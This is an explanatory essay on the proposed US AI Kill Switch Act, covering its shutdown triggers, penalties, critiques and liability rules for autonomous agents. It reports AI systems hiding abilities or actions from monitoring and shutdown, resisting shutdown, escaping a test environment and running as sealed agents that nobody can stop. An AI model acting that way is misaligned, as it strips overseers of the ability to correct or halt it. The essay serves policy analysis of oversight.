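Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

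A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' summary also lists throttling, or slowing the system, as a duty, but under the bill itself it is one of several milder measures that the department must consider requiring. The company would also have to report incidents within 15 days after learning of them.

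The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
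- the system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for ignoring an order, and $2 million for other violations.

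The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks in a controlled environment, and during "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. This makes it unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite as a reason for it. The break-in began in a test, but the models had left their controlled environment, so the Secretary might still have been able to act.

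The duty requires a live stop, because a preset stop can't be used to carry out an order that the Secretary gives after launch. A covered company that launched its own sealed agent would break the law, whatever preset stops the agent had. A shutdown order would also require the company to preserve records of the model's activity and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A preset stop that erased either would conflict with that requirement.

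But most enclave-hosted agents come from small developers, who would have no obligations under the bill. If such an agent buys its text from a covered company, the company can comply by cutting off the agent's account, and the agent stops working unless it finds another supplier. If the agent runs a downloaded model inside its enclave, no covered company can shut down that copy. When updating the definitions, the department would have to consider how companies release their weights, but a new definition can't recall copies already downloaded.

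The bill, H.R. 9917, is not law. The official record of the U.S. Congress lists it as introduced in the House, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 12 November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. *AI Kill Switches* also links to two other bills in Congress and to a September executive order in which California's governor set out to advance a kill switch.

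### Who decides, and what goes dark

The bill's sponsors, Reps. Lieu and Moran, argue that no law now requires the makers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), their press release, cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let drivers go faster. He expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in markets where mistakes are costly.

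Lieu and Moran also want to replace improvised powers with a clear procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. The government had in effect used export controls as a live stop, although no legislature had designed them for that purpose. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts.

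*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it is justified. The House bill answers the first question by naming the Secretary, but the criticism is fairer on the other two. An order could suspend one account or a whole model that many businesses depend on, and the only guide to its scope is that the action must be proportionate. The loss-of-control clause sets no minimum harm, so read literally, it might cover a sufficiently large model that orders live fish for a vending business.

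Feldgoise and colleagues also point out that an official who wants to stop an agent has to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive way to halt it, and reach whoever controls that mechanism, who may not be the developer. Cutting the electricity isn't a dependable fallback. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power, and officials might not know which building the agent was in. These problems are worse if the agent runs in an enclave on a stranger's machine, but an expiry date in its code works without anybody having to find the agent.

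O'Grady (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that compulsory switches are back doors that would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a company that serves a model from its own computers can already cut off its users. The new danger would come from giving outsiders access to that ability, or from adding it to systems that companies run on their own premises.

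### Who answers for an agent nobody controls

There is little case law on agents whose operators have given up control, so courts have to apply older principles. An operator who gives up control still chose to launch the agent, and had full control when making that choice. Some platforms assign responsibility by contract. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made users personally responsible for what their agents do, according to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*. Such terms bind the user and the platform, but they don't determine what a stranger harmed by the agent can claim.

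In the United States, a stranger would usually have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. The classic test comes from an accident involving something left unattended. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

B < PL,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. He held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

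The earlier example of expiry dates shows how this might apply. Weekly relaunches at $50 each cost $2,600 a year and reduce the year's expected harm by about $57,900, from about $59,200 to about $1,270, so an operator who set no expiry date would look careless.

Adding a live stop to the weekly relaunches could prevent at most the remaining $1,270. If the resulting loss of trust would cost the agent more than that, the formula doesn't require a live stop. An attested preset stop could therefore count as reasonable care, provided it leaves little harm for a live stop to prevent. The case for a live stop is stronger if some failures persist after relaunching. If the agent could lose everything in a minute, neither kind of stop helps much, and a court might ask whether it was reasonable to launch the agent with so much money.

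A court might also refuse to count lost trust as a burden. A stranger whom the agent defrauds, unlike the depositors, never chose an agent that nobody could stop and gained nothing from its independence. Courts also treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof, and common practice would count against the operator. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a proposal from OpenAI, treats interruptibility as a practice separate from automatic monitoring. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch capabilities in their contracts.

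Attestation would help an operator prove that the stop was in the code at launch, but not that it worked. For that, the operator would also need records of tests, including tests showing that the agent could no longer act once stopped.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, victims have to show only that a product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts judge defects as of the moment the product left the manufacturer's control. For a sealed agent that moment is the launch, which may protect its developer from claims about faults that arose later, but not from claims that the agent was launched without an adequate stop. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so depositors would have to rely on other law.

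Zittrain suggested capping the liability of developers who label their agents, which would give them more certainty and a reason to join the labelling scheme. A legislature could limit that protection to agents with an attested expiry date and spending cap. Victims would bear the cost of any harm above the liability cap, unless the law also required the operator to post a bond or buy insurance before launch.
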